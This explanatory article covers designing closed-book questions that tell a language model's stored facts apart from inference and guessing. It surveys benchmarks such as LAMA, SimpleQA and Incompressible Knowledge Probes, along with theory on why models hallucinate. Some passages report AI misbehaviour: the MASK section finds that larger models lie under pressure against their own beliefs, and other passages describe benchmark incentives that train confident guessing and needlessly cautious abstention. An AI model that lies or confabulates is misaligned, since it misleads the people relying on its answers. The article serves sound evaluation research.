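# Test questions that separate what a language model has stored from what it infers

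## What a recall-only question is and what it can show

A language model learns many facts while being trained to predict how text continues. Evaluators ask it questions to find out which facts it has learned and which it hasn't. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) gives the example of the French actor Jean Marais. Someone who has never heard of him can guess his native language, because Jean is a typical French name. The name gives no hint of his exact date of birth. A correct date is therefore good evidence that the model has stored that fact, while a correct native language is only very weak evidence that it has stored the language.

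The date question is a *recall-only question*, one that a model can answer reliably only if it has stored that specific fact, though a lucky guess is always possible. Recall-only questions are useful for finding where a model's knowledge ends because better reasoning does not help with them. A new model that beats its predecessor on a general test may know more or may just reason better. On the birth dates of minor actors, it should improve only if it has stored more dates or has become better at recalling the ones it has.

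### Closed-book question answering

Evaluators ask such questions *closed-book*. The model gets only the question, with no documents, search or other tools, so the answer has to come from the model itself.

The practice grew out of fill-in-the-blank tests, which linguists call cloze tests. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues built the first large one for this purpose, called LAMA. They turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ____", and gave them to several models, including BERT, a Google model trained largely by filling gaps. Each model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for each gap, and Petroni and colleagues counted the fact as known if the right word came first.

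The larger version of BERT ranked the right birthplace first for 16.1% of people and the right date of birth first for 1.4%. (LAMA accepted only answers of a single token, a word or piece of a word, so the "date" cannot have been a full one.) Always answering with the most common date in the test would have scored 1.9%, so the date score is no evidence of stored facts. The birthplace score is well above the 4.6% for always naming the most common birthplace, but it is harder to interpret. Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which names and places tend to occur together, and might not be right "for the right reasons".

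A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) gave this kind of test its name in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, comparing a model without documents to a student in a closed-book exam. Most question-answering systems of the time took an open-book exam, because they searched a text collection before answering. Roberts and colleagues took T5, a family of Google models that write out their answers, and trained it further on questions and answers from three existing datasets, leaving out the accompanying documents. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz-league questions, the score rose from 29.1 for a model with 220 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 50.1 for one with 11 billion. Some of that gain surely comes from the bigger model storing more knowledge, but quiz questions are full of clues, and the score doesn't separate stored answers from well-informed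 guesses. Roberts and colleagues also noted that their model "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". Current chat models don't need this extra training, so an evaluator can turn off search and ask the questions directly.

### The terms

A *stored fact* is one that the model took in during training and can reproduce under at least some conditions. *Recall* is producing that fact in answer to a question. *Inference* is working out the answer from other facts, from regularities such as the origins of names, or from clues in the question. *Guessing* is picking among plausible candidates with no real ground for the choice. Inference and guessing can overlap, as when somebody puts the founding of an unfamiliar university in the nineteenth century. The border between them matters little for measurement, because the *guess rate* includes both. It is the share of a set of questions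 that a model without the facts would still get right.

*Abstention* is when a model replies that it does not know the answer. A refusal on policy grounds does not count, because a model may decline to discuss a subject it has stored in detail.

The *knowledge boundary* separates the facts a model can supply under stated test conditions from those it cannot. The definition includes the conditions because researchers draw the boundary in very different places. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if the model answers correctly under at least one wording. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) say that a model knows a fact only if most of its answers are right on each of four questions, two of which ask about the fact in reverse. The same model can pass one test and fail the other on the same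 fact. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), names the two boundaries. The "parametric" boundary includes every fact that some possible wording would bring out. The "outward" boundary, the only one that can be observed, includes the facts the model gets right on all the wordings an evaluator tried.

*Confabulation* here means giving a specific answer as fact with no stored fact behind it. Other papers define the word in conflicting ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, in that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reserves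 the word for questions that a model gets wrong under every rewording, instruction and sampling setting tried, without ever expressing doubt. It would class the sotorasib error as a "semantic illusion" instead, meaning an error on something the model can get right when asked again. Both papers define the word by behaviour that anyone can observe, whereas the definition used here requires the evaluator to establish the cause, which is that the model has no stored fact.

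### False facts that a model has learned

A model can give a wrong answer without confabulating, because it may have correctly recalled an error in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions on which people often hold false beliefs, calls such answers imitative falsehoods. An answer can also be wrong because it is out of date. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) describe a model whose training text stops in September 2023 and which answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That has been false since Paris 2024, but it is consistent with the training text, so Bang and colleagues do not call it a hallucination.

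In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) searched training text for the sources of models' errors, checking whether it contained the correct fact, a false version, or neither. The results depended heavily on the subject. When eight models wrote code that called for software packages missing from the public index, between 38% and 72% of those packages, depending on the model, appeared somewhere in the text, for instance as a module inside someone's own project. By contrast, when models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text. These figures are rough. Seven of the eight code-writing models have unpublished training data, so Ravichander and colleagues had to search public stand-ins, and finding a name in a corpus shows only that a model could have learned it there. Still, an evaluator who wants to count confabulations should avoid questions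 that have a popular wrong answer.

### What a reply can mean

For any one fact, a model is in one of three states, and it can reply in one of three ways.

| State of the model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored and reachable | Recall | A slip, or a lie if something in the prompt rewards one | Needless caution |
| Stored but not reached | Inference or luck, even though the fact is there | Failed recall, with another answer in its place | An accurate report for this wording, but no sign that the fact is absent |
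| Not stored | Inference or a lucky guess | Confabulation, or recall of a false fact from the training text | Correct abstention |

The evaluator can see which column a reply falls in but has to infer the row. Slips occur because a model's replies vary from run to run, so a model that is right nine times in ten can still give a wrong answer. Needless caution can be a side effect of training that rewards a model for admitting ignorance. Even in strong models, many facts fall in the middle row. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall a quarter to a third of the facts in their test when answering directly, though they could reproduce nearly all of them in the original context.

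Recall-only questions make inference impossible and lucky guesses rare, so the right answers in the first column almost always come from recall. Wrong answers and abstentions, in the other two columns, can still have several causes, but it helps to count them separately. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks models to describe entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave accurate descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama's description was wrong in 30% of cases and Gemma's in 58.7%. By subtraction, Llama abstained in about 31% of cases and Gemma in under 3%.

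### The basic argument

Suppose nobody could infer the answer to a question, the model has not stored it, and the model is free to say it doesn't know. The model can then only abstain or make something up, so any specific answer it states as fact is a confabulation.

This holds even when the answer happens to be right, though well-chosen questions make that rare. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that a question about someone's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, but in three attempts the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

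The argument also runs in the other direction, from right answers to storage. Let *s* be the share of questions on which the model recalls the answer, let *g* be the guess rate, and suppose the model guesses whenever it cannot recall. The share of its right answers that come from recall is then

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,g}$$

If a model recalls one birthday in ten and guesses the rest at random, its chance *g* of guessing correctly is 1/365, and about 98% of its correct answers come from recall. With questions that it can guess correctly half the time, that share falls to about 18%, even though the model has stored just as much.

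### What the argument assumes

A recall-only question has to be impossible to answer by inference, though no question meets this condition completely. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), a benchmark of 1,400 questions of graded obscurity, targets facts that nobody can derive, compute or infer from other facts or from regularities in language. Li concedes that some guessability remains. For example, the founding year of an institution probably falls between 1500 and 2025, which leaves about 500 candidates, or roughly nine bits of information ($\log_2 500 \approx 9$). The guess rate measures how closely a question meets the condition, which can also depend on how the model runs. Many current models generate intermediate text before the final answer, known as *thinking*, which gives them more room for inference. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch thinking off when they test whether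 a fact is stored.

The fact also has to be missing from the model, which is the hardest thing to show because a model that fails on one wording may succeed on the next. Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge. They treat their count of confabulations as an upper bound on the number of facts the model cannot reach, since trying more wordings can only lower that count by bringing out right answers. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave suggest, but do not prove, that it had no birthday stored.

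Finally, the prompt must not force an answer. LAMA's design forced one, since BERT had to rank the candidate words and could not decline. A wrong top-ranked word shows that BERT did not retrieve the fact, but a ranking is not an assertion, so it makes little sense to call the error confabulation. A multiple-choice test with no "I don't know" option has the same defect.

Training creates a milder pressure to guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can only help the score, and developers who tune models to such benchmarks end up with models that guess. This pressure doesn't count as forcing, because a model that answers when the prompt plainly allows abstention is showing the habit the evaluator set out to measure.

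### Claims that depend on the separation

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a test of honesty, defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's own belief, made so that somebody will accept it as true. To find the belief, the researchers ask the model neutral questions several times, then compare the answers with its statements under pressure. If the neutral answers are inconsistent or show no knowledge, they record "no belief" and count no lie, since a model that makes up a statistic it never knew is not contradicting a belief. Skipping the neutral questions can reverse a result. Across 27 models, those with more training compute were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so treating accuracy as honesty would have given the wrong direction for the trend.

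Hallucination rates have a similar problem. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in their titles, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Different papers therefore add up different cells of the table to get their rates, so we learn little from comparing them.

The stakes are probably highest when somebody claims that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on text from which they had removed biology relevant to weapons, and then had to show that the models lacked that knowledge. The usual test is WMDP-Bio, whose four-option biology questions stand in for the dangerous material. They found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They had trained their unfiltered comparison model only until it reached 50% on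 the same test, so a rule that requires no biology comes within four points of it. They therefore removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions.

O'Brien and colleagues also wrote 1,000 new questions and asked them both closed-book and with a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage in view, so poor reading is unlikely to explain their low scores elsewhere. The two lower rows of the table remain possible explanations. A model scores equally low whether it lacks a fact or has stored it but fails to retrieve it, and a stored fact may still come out when someone asks differently. The researchers therefore also tried to draw the facts out, for instance by prompting the models with 16 sample questions and their answers.

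## Choosing facts that cannot be worked out

Poerner and colleagues tested BERT on Jean Marais and on other French-speaking actors whose names are weaker clues to their language. BERT gave Italian as the native language of Daniel Ceccaldi, Albanian for Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane. It seems to have inferred the language from the names. This works well on most test sets, because most people with Italian-sounding names do speak Italian. To measure stored facts, an evaluator therefore has to choose kinds of fact for which such inferences fail.

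### Names that give the answer away

Poerner and colleagues tested how much of BERT's score came from names by deleting the LAMA questions in which a name hints at the answer. They called the remaining set LAMA-UHN, for "unhelpful names". A string-match filter removed every question whose answer is part of the subject's name, such as which company produces the Fiat Multipla. This filter deleted 12% of all questions and 81% of those about manufacturers.

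The researchers then used a person-name filter to remove questions with subtler clues in people's names. They took each person's first name and surname separately and had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ____". If the right answer was among BERT's top three for either name, they deleted the question. They used similar sentences about cities and countries for questions on birthplace, place of death and nationality. The filter removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

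BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, scored 29.2% on the original questions, 22.3% after the string-match filter and 20.2% after both filters, a loss of nearly a third. Poerner and colleagues also tested a variant of BERT-base in which they replaced the subject's name with a list of numbers computed from Wikipedia's text and links. This variant has no access to the name's spelling, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%. It should have fallen much further if the deleted questions had simply been easier for reasons unrelated to names.

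The person-name filter depends on what BERT associates with a name, which limits its reuse. A larger model probably recognises more names as Basque or Gujarati, so it may easily guess answers that BERT couldn't. It makes sense to rerun the filter with the model under test. The filter also removes some facts that the model has stored, because a name can hint at the answer even when the model didn't rely on it.

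### Wording that gives the answer away

BERT can also guess without a name. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) blanked out the subject as well as the answer, so that the larger version of BERT had to complete "____ was born in ____". It could only rank the places that tend to follow those words. Yet for more than half of the 41 kinds of fact in the test, these predictions correlated above 0.6 with BERT's predictions when the subject was included. This effect is called *prompt bias*, because the wording of the prompt pulls the model towards certain answers regardless of the subject.

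Prompt bias raises a score when the favoured answers are common in the test. This is often the case in LAMA, where the five most common answers to each kind of question cover 48% of the questions on average. Cao and colleagues built a comparison set, WIKI-UNI, with the same kinds of fact but with every answer equally frequent, so that the top five cover under 8%. BERT's predictions hardly changed, with its five most frequent answers making up 58% of them on LAMA and 52% on WIKI-UNI, but its score fell from 30.4% to 16.5%. Some of that fall may be because WIKI-UNI has more rare answers, and BERT may have stored fewer facts about those. But a model that was mostly recalling facts would have changed its answers along with the questions.

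This makes it hard to interpret the gains from better wording. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) searched automatically for better wordings and raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6%. They took the higher figure as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows, which is right if good wording only helps the model find stored facts. Cao and colleagues found some of the winning wordings odd. For the place where somebody worked, "x was born in y" scored 40.3%, compared with 11.0% for "x used to work in y". For citizenship, "x returned to y" scored 43.6%, compared with zero for "x is y citizen".

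"Was born in" probably helps BERT name a workplace by bringing up cities that are common answers in that part of LAMA. It is hard to see why a sentence about birth would help it recall the workplace itself. Cao and colleagues compared three families of wordings and found that scores were highest where the predictions made without a subject were closest to LAMA's own mix of answers. Some of the gain that Jiang and colleagues measured could still come from recall, but we can't tell how much from the score.

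Chat models answer whole questions instead of filling gaps, but a question that begins "In which country" presumably still makes some answers more likely than others. Counting how often each answer occurs in a planned test, and working out what a model would score by always giving the most common one, takes a few minutes.

### Facts that cannot be compressed

LAMA-UHN and WIKI-UNI repair an existing test, whereas in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li tried to start from facts with few clues. Li describes a fact as an entity, an attribute and a value, such as Hunan Normal University, its founding year and 1938. The fact is incompressible if nobody can work out the value. A model can learn the rules of addition once and use them for any number of sums, but it has to store each founding year separately.

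Li's estimate of about nine bits for a founding year assumes that some 500 possible years are equally likely. Far more universities date from the twentieth century than from the sixteenth, so the true figure is lower. The number of possible answers can also be a poor guide to the guess rate, which depends on how likely the best guess is. Suppose 60% of the people in a test are American and the rest come from 150 other countries. There are 151 possible answers, but always answering "American" is right 60% of the time.

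The benchmark excludes any question with an answer that follows from a rule, such as arithmetic on years, alphabetical order or the systematic naming of chemical elements. Li also left out researchers in machine learning, partly because the places where they publish make their field easy to predict, and partly because their work is so common in training text. (Other filters deal with ambiguous names, which are a problem of wording.)

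For other computer scientists, asking only for the field would still be too easy, because a model that has never come across Dan Schatzberg can guess "computer architecture", a popular field, and be right. Li's questions therefore also ask for a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with the person, and an answer that has only the right field gets half a point. A guess can still earn that half point, but a full point requires a detail that is hard to guess. Questions about many other facts can be made much harder to guess in the same way, by asking for the town instead of the country, or the day instead of the year.

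The finished benchmark sorts its questions into seven tiers of obscurity. After dropping 89 of the 1,400 questions as faulty, Li compared the scores of 93 open models, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameter count, and this log-linear fit accounts for 91% of the variation between models ($R^2 = 0.910$). Li also used the fit to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Those estimates are very rough, because the 90% prediction interval extends by a factor of 3.2 in either direction. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the interval runs from 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion parameters.

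Reasoning appears to help little with Li's questions. If it helped, newer models would beat older ones of the same size, but models of a given size gained only about 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, they gained about two points a month. Thinking before answering added only 2.3 points on average on Li's questions and nothing in the hardest tier. Greater caution in newer models could mask a small gain, because a refusal scores zero, but the difference from GPQA is large.

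Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the first version of the study. They flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, and found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from nearly 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised version of the study, which supplies the figures above, no longer penalises wrong answers. The finding of no improvement over time held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried. The size estimates therefore deserve little trust, but there is good evidence that the questions are hard to answer by reasoning.

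Choosing an obscure subject makes a model less likely to have stored the answer, but it doesn't make the answer harder to guess. The hardest tier contains only questions that all six of Li's reference models got wrong, yet the median model answers about 8% of them correctly and the best models 22–28%. Li attributes this partly to lucky or half-informed guesses, and about nine of the questions were too easy for the tier. One sample question asks which country Tadekho Hill is in. Few people have heard of the hill, but the answer, Canada, is a reasonable guess for any hill. Another asks what the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into. The answer is the Soyana, which is much harder to guess.

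### Arbitrary facts and the singleton rate

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives a mathematical account of arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out, and distinguishes them from systematic ones. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two examples. A model can use a rule to tell that 2.345754 is less than 8.754, even if it has never seen the two numbers together, but no rule would let it work out that *The Shining* came out in 1977.

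Kalai and colleagues define arbitrary facts precisely in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Each question has a list of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen at random, with every answer equally likely and each question independent of the others. Under this definition, learning a million birthdays does not help a model guess another. Real birthdays fit the definition closely, founding years less closely, and native languages very poorly.

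They derived from this a minimum error rate for *base models*, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. It depends on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. A model could memorise facts it has seen once, but the share of such facts indicates how many others it has not seen at all, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has made 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. About one in five of the next sightings should then be of a new species. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, about a fifth of further birthday questions from the same source will concern people whose birthdays the model has not seen. It can only guess those, and 364 out of 365 guesses will be wrong.

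With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate satisfies

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers available for question *c* (364 for birthdays), *N* is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, a billion examples and δ = 0, the two middle terms come to about 0.5 percentage points each, and the model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million examples, the term in *N* alone subtracts nearly 12 points, so the bound is much weaker.

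Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum. Apart from another small term in *N*, its error rate on birthdays need be no higher than

$$\text{sr}\left(1-\frac{1}{365}\right)$$

which is the singleton rate minus the lucky guesses.

The bound's usefulness to an evaluator is limited by the term δ, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the answers it rates as fairly likely and the total that the training text gives to those same answers. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. But a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, which the theorem allows because that model's δ is large. The bound therefore sets no useful minimum error rate for a chat model that has learned to abstain.

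Kalai and colleagues also assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that test questions follow the same distribution as the training examples. They expect real models to do worse where these assumptions fail. Models do better when answers are partly predictable, because they can then get some unseen facts right.

Uzunoglu and colleagues worked out a version for that case. They add a "frontier" of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but do not settle, each with a probability of being true between α and β. For every false statement a model draws from the frontier, it should on average produce between α/(1−α) and β/(1−β) true ones. If α and β are both one half, that means one true statement for each false one. They studied scientific discovery, using models that proposed chemical formulas and changes to DNA. The nationality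 of an unfamiliar person with a telling name is much the same kind of case, because the model has not stored the nationality but has the name as evidence.

Miao and Kearns (2025) found some experimental support for the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. In their controlled simulations, hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts seen once. When they gave extra weight to about 6% of the training examples, calibration got worse and hallucination fell by half in some cases, as the δ in the bound would allow.

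However, a model may still get a fact wrong even if it appears often in training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that books and articles are usually mentioned many times, on home pages, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet invented references have been a prominent kind of hallucination. This doesn't contradict the bound, because the singleton rate sets only a minimum for the error rate. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

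### Correcting a score for guesses

Few facts are perfectly arbitrary, so it helps to be able to subtract the guesses. Let *k* be the share of facts the model knows (called *s* in the earlier formula for right answers), and let *g* be the guess rate. If the model recalls everything it knows and guesses the rest, its accuracy *p* is

$$p = k + (1-k)\,g \qquad\text{and so}\qquad k = \frac{p-g}{1-g}$$

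Suppose a model gets 68% right on a nationality test where guessing alone would get 60%. The share of answers it has stored is then *k* = (0.68 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.20. On the same people's exact birthdays, where the guessing rate *g* is 1/365, it gets about 20% right, so *k* is again about 0.20. The scores differ by 48 points even though the model has stored about the same share of each kind of fact.

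Even after the correction, a high guess rate magnifies every error. With 200 questions of each kind, the 95% margin on *k* is about ±6 points for birthdays and ±16 for nationality. Getting the same precision for nationality would take more than eight times as many questions. A mistake in *g* distorts *k* even more. If the true guess rate for nationality is 65%, *k* drops to 9%, and if it is 55%, *k* rises to 29%, whereas doubling the guess rate for birthdays barely changes *k*.

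The guess rate is hard to measure. A first estimate is the score from always giving the most common answer, but a model that also uses names will do better than that. A more realistic method is to ask about facts too new for the model to have stored, as Kassner and Schütze (2020) did in *BERT-kNN*. They collected facts from Wikipedia pages created between January and May 2020, after BERT's training. BERT-base got 18.8% of these right, compared with 29.1% on the part of LAMA with the same kinds of fact. Taking 18.8% as the guess rate gives a *k* of about 13%, less than half the raw score. This figure is rough, because the two sets don't cover exactly the same kinds of fact, and a page created in 2020 can describe someone who had been famous for decades.

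The formula fails if the model declines to answer some questions. Suppose it has stored 20% of the nationalities, guesses on half of the others and declines the rest. Its accuracy is 44%, and the formula gives a *k* of −40%, which is obviously wrong. If the model declined fewer questions, *k* would still be too low but would look plausible.

Partial knowledge raises the estimate. A model may have learned that somebody was a Victorian engineer without learning when he was born, and it will then guess the year correctly more often than *g*. The formula counts the extra correct guesses as known dates. False facts in the training text lower the estimate slightly, because the model repeats them where it would otherwise have had a chance of guessing right.

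The guess rate also must apply to the questions whose answers the model has not stored. If the famous people in a test are mostly American and the obscure ones are not, then 60% is too high for the people whose nationality the model has to guess, and *k* comes out too low.

Different kinds of fact also need separate calculations. If a test is half nationalities and half birthdays, and the model knows 50% of the nationalities and 10% of the birthdays, it knows 30% of the answers overall. But putting the average accuracy and the average guess rate into the formula gives about 21%.

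### Which facts to choose

The table runs from facts that are easy to guess to ones that are nearly impossible. The order is partly a judgement, because nobody has measured all of these guess rates on the same model.

| Kind of fact | What a guesser can use | Evidence or arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of a product; what a place is named after | The subject's name often contains the answer | Poerner and colleagues' string-match filter removed 81% and 75% of these questions |
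| Native language; nationality | Personal names, and a few dominant answers | Their person-name filter removed 58% and 56% |
| Country of a place; a researcher's field | A short list with some very common entries | Tadekho Hill is in Li's hardest tier, but "Canada" is an easy guess |
| City of birth | Names, and the pull of big cities | Always naming the commonest birthplace scores 4.6% on LAMA |
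| Founding year | Typical periods for each kind of institution | About 500 candidates, so at most nine bits |
| Day and month of birth | Almost nothing | 365 candidates, about 8.5 bits |
| Full date of birth | The person's career suggests a rough year | About 18,000 candidates if the year could be any of 50, or 14 bits |

Founding years come before birthdays in the table, despite having more possible answers, because they cluster. They are useful for studying confabulation because models seldom decline to answer questions about them. Li found wrong-answer rates of 37–47% on questions about years and under 1% on capitals, though capitals are also much better known. Individual questions can still be far easier than their row suggests. For example, the football club TSV 1860 Munich has its founding year in its name, so the string-match filter is worth running even on dates.

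## Writing a question with one checkable answer

Even a fact that is nearly impossible to guess makes a bad question if the wording allows more than one correct answer. One of Li's early drafts was "In what year was Putnam founded?" Li had taken the answer from Wikidata, a free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, which gave the year for the town of Putnam in Connecticut. But Florida has a Putnam County, and if a model had correctly recalled the county's year, the evaluator would have wrongly counted its answer as a confabulation.

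OpenAI's SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, quickly became a standard closed-book test. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) sets out the rules that its question writers had to follow. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions and repaired some of those they kept. Their repairs show which rules are hardest to follow.

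### One answer that will not change

"Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" has at least two right answers, Chicago and a law firm, so SimpleQA's writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". They also had to avoid questions whose answers could change. Meredith's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* depends on the season, so the question has to name the season. Wei and colleagues did not let writers just add "as of 2023", which they thought contrived. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a later benchmark, similarly requires that the fact be permanent or that the question include a date, as when asking who was US president in 1995.

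Two people independently answered every SimpleQA question, and Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites. They then gave 1,000 of the questions to a third person, whose answers differed from the official ones in 56 cases. Half of those were mistakes by the third person or the automatic grader. The other 28 were real faults, so Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%. One faulty question asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether to drive or fly. Another asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at a particular exhibition, but it had appeared there in both 2014 and 2015. In a third case, reputable websites disagreed about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

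Haas and colleagues found many more faults. After reducing their set to 1,218 questions, they checked for conflicting sources and removed another 145 (12%) because the wording was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. Their check was probably stricter, but they had also favoured questions that three strong models all got wrong. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right one will appear to fail, so any test built from models' failures will tend to collect faulty questions. Li found the same problem in five questions from the hardest of the benchmark's seven tiers. When Li corrected their answers, all five dropped to the fifth tier because some models had already been answering them correctly.

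With search turned on, models answered nearly all of the final 1,000 questions correctly. This suggests that few serious faults remain, although Haas and colleagues had also used models with search to find the conflicts.

A set of questions can have faults that no single question shows. SimpleQA included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. Each may be fine by itself, but together they made up 2.7% of the test, so a model trained on one good history of the Colombian department of Boyacá would score higher without having much more general knowledge. Haas and colleagues removed near-duplicates like these and kept only one question per source page.

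### How precise the answer must be

"When" can be answered with a century, a year or a day, so SimpleQA's question writers had to ask "what year" or "what date". Haas and colleagues still found SimpleQA questions that asked for a month and year but had a full date as the official answer, and others whose official answer was less specific than the question required.

Numbers are more difficult. SimpleQA instructed its grader to accept a number only if it was right to the last significant figure. The official answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, so a model that answered 8,333 got no credit, though it was within 1%. Haas and colleagues wrote an acceptable range into each numerical answer. They required exact answers for counts up to about 50, and allowed errors of roughly 1% for numbers up to 10,000 and 5% for larger ones. This change alone raised the score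 of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4.

However, a range makes an answer easier to guess. For the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, the revised test accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. Someone who remembers only that the castle gets a little over two million visitors a year would probably pass. The range is reasonable for measuring how accurate a model's answers are, but an answer within it is weak evidence that the model has stored the 2018 figure. A number that sources agree on exactly is better for a recall-only question.

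### Namesakes and outdated records

Questions about obscure subjects are especially likely to be ambiguous, because an obscure place or person often shares a name with a better-known one. Li audited the obscure questions taken from Wikidata and found that about 12% used a bare name that could refer to more than one thing. "St. Lawrence University" could mean the one in Kampala or the more famous one in New York, and "Madonna and Child" could be any of dozens of paintings.

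Li's remedy was to add a qualifier from a field of the Wikidata record other than the one that holds the answer. The qualifier might be a year, country, region, genre, language or publisher. For example, a question about who painted *The Virgin of Carmel* gives the painting's date, 1522, which distinguishes it from others with similar titles without naming the painter.

A qualifier doesn't help if the recorded answer is wrong. The original obscure questions from Wikidata asked almost entirely about founding years. When Li looked for more varied facts to replace some of them, between 33% and 46% of the candidates failed a check against other web sources. The failure rate varied widely by kind of fact. All the answers about which body of water a river flows into passed, as did about 95% of founding years, but only half of the screenwriters and a quarter of the company headquarters did. Wikidata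 still placed the electronics company Roku in Los Gatos years after its move to San Jose, and for sculptures it often listed the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the artist. These percentages are rough because they come from only about 120 checks, but when Li searched only for the more reliable kinds of fact in two later rounds, 29 of the 30 candidates checked passed.

Li also ran an automatic check on the 1,400 released questions, which flagged 89. For each researcher, the program searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for another person with the same name at a different institution who had at least 100 citations. This flagged 59 questions. Another 29 were about things that shared a name with something of the same type and had no qualifier to tell them apart, and the last had an answer Li already knew was wrong. A check for shared names can't find wrong answers in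 general, which may partly explain why *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* reported a higher fault rate, around 10%, in the first version.

Removing the 89 questions changed Li's overall results little, improving the fit between models' scores and their sizes only from $R^2 = 0.900$ to $0.910$. A few faulty questions add some noise to an average over many models. They do much more harm when an evaluator wants to know whether a model has stored a particular fact, or looks through its wrong answers for confabulations. Sixteen of Li's hardest questions originally asked about computer scientists who, as far as Li could find, did not exist. OpenAlex had listed chemists, virologists and others as computer scientists. A model that correctly said "I don't know" would have been marked as failing to recall the answer.

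### Clues in the wording

Haas and colleagues classified 3.7% of their final questions as possibly requiring reasoning. One asks which "famous drummer" opened a taco restaurant in Norco, California, in 2004 (Travis Barker). A model that has never read about the restaurant could still guess Barker because he is a famous drummer from southern California. Deleting "famous drummer" removes the clue but may make the question ambiguous, because a restaurant can have several owners. It is safer to ask in which town Barker opened a taco restaurant in 2004, if sources show that he opened only one that year.

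The qualifiers that distinguish namesakes can also be clues. After Li added qualifiers to candidates for the hardest tier, about 30% of them became too easy for it. Some models may have stored the fact all along and only needed to know which subject the question meant. But the date 1522 also rules out every painter who was not working then, and a river's region rules out most of the seas and rivers it could flow into. Taking the qualifier from another field keeps the answer out of the question, but the qualifier still narrows the possibilities. One way to check is to keep the qualifier and remove the name, as in "Who painted a picture of the Virgin in 1522?" If the model gives the same right answer, the qualifier may have been enough.

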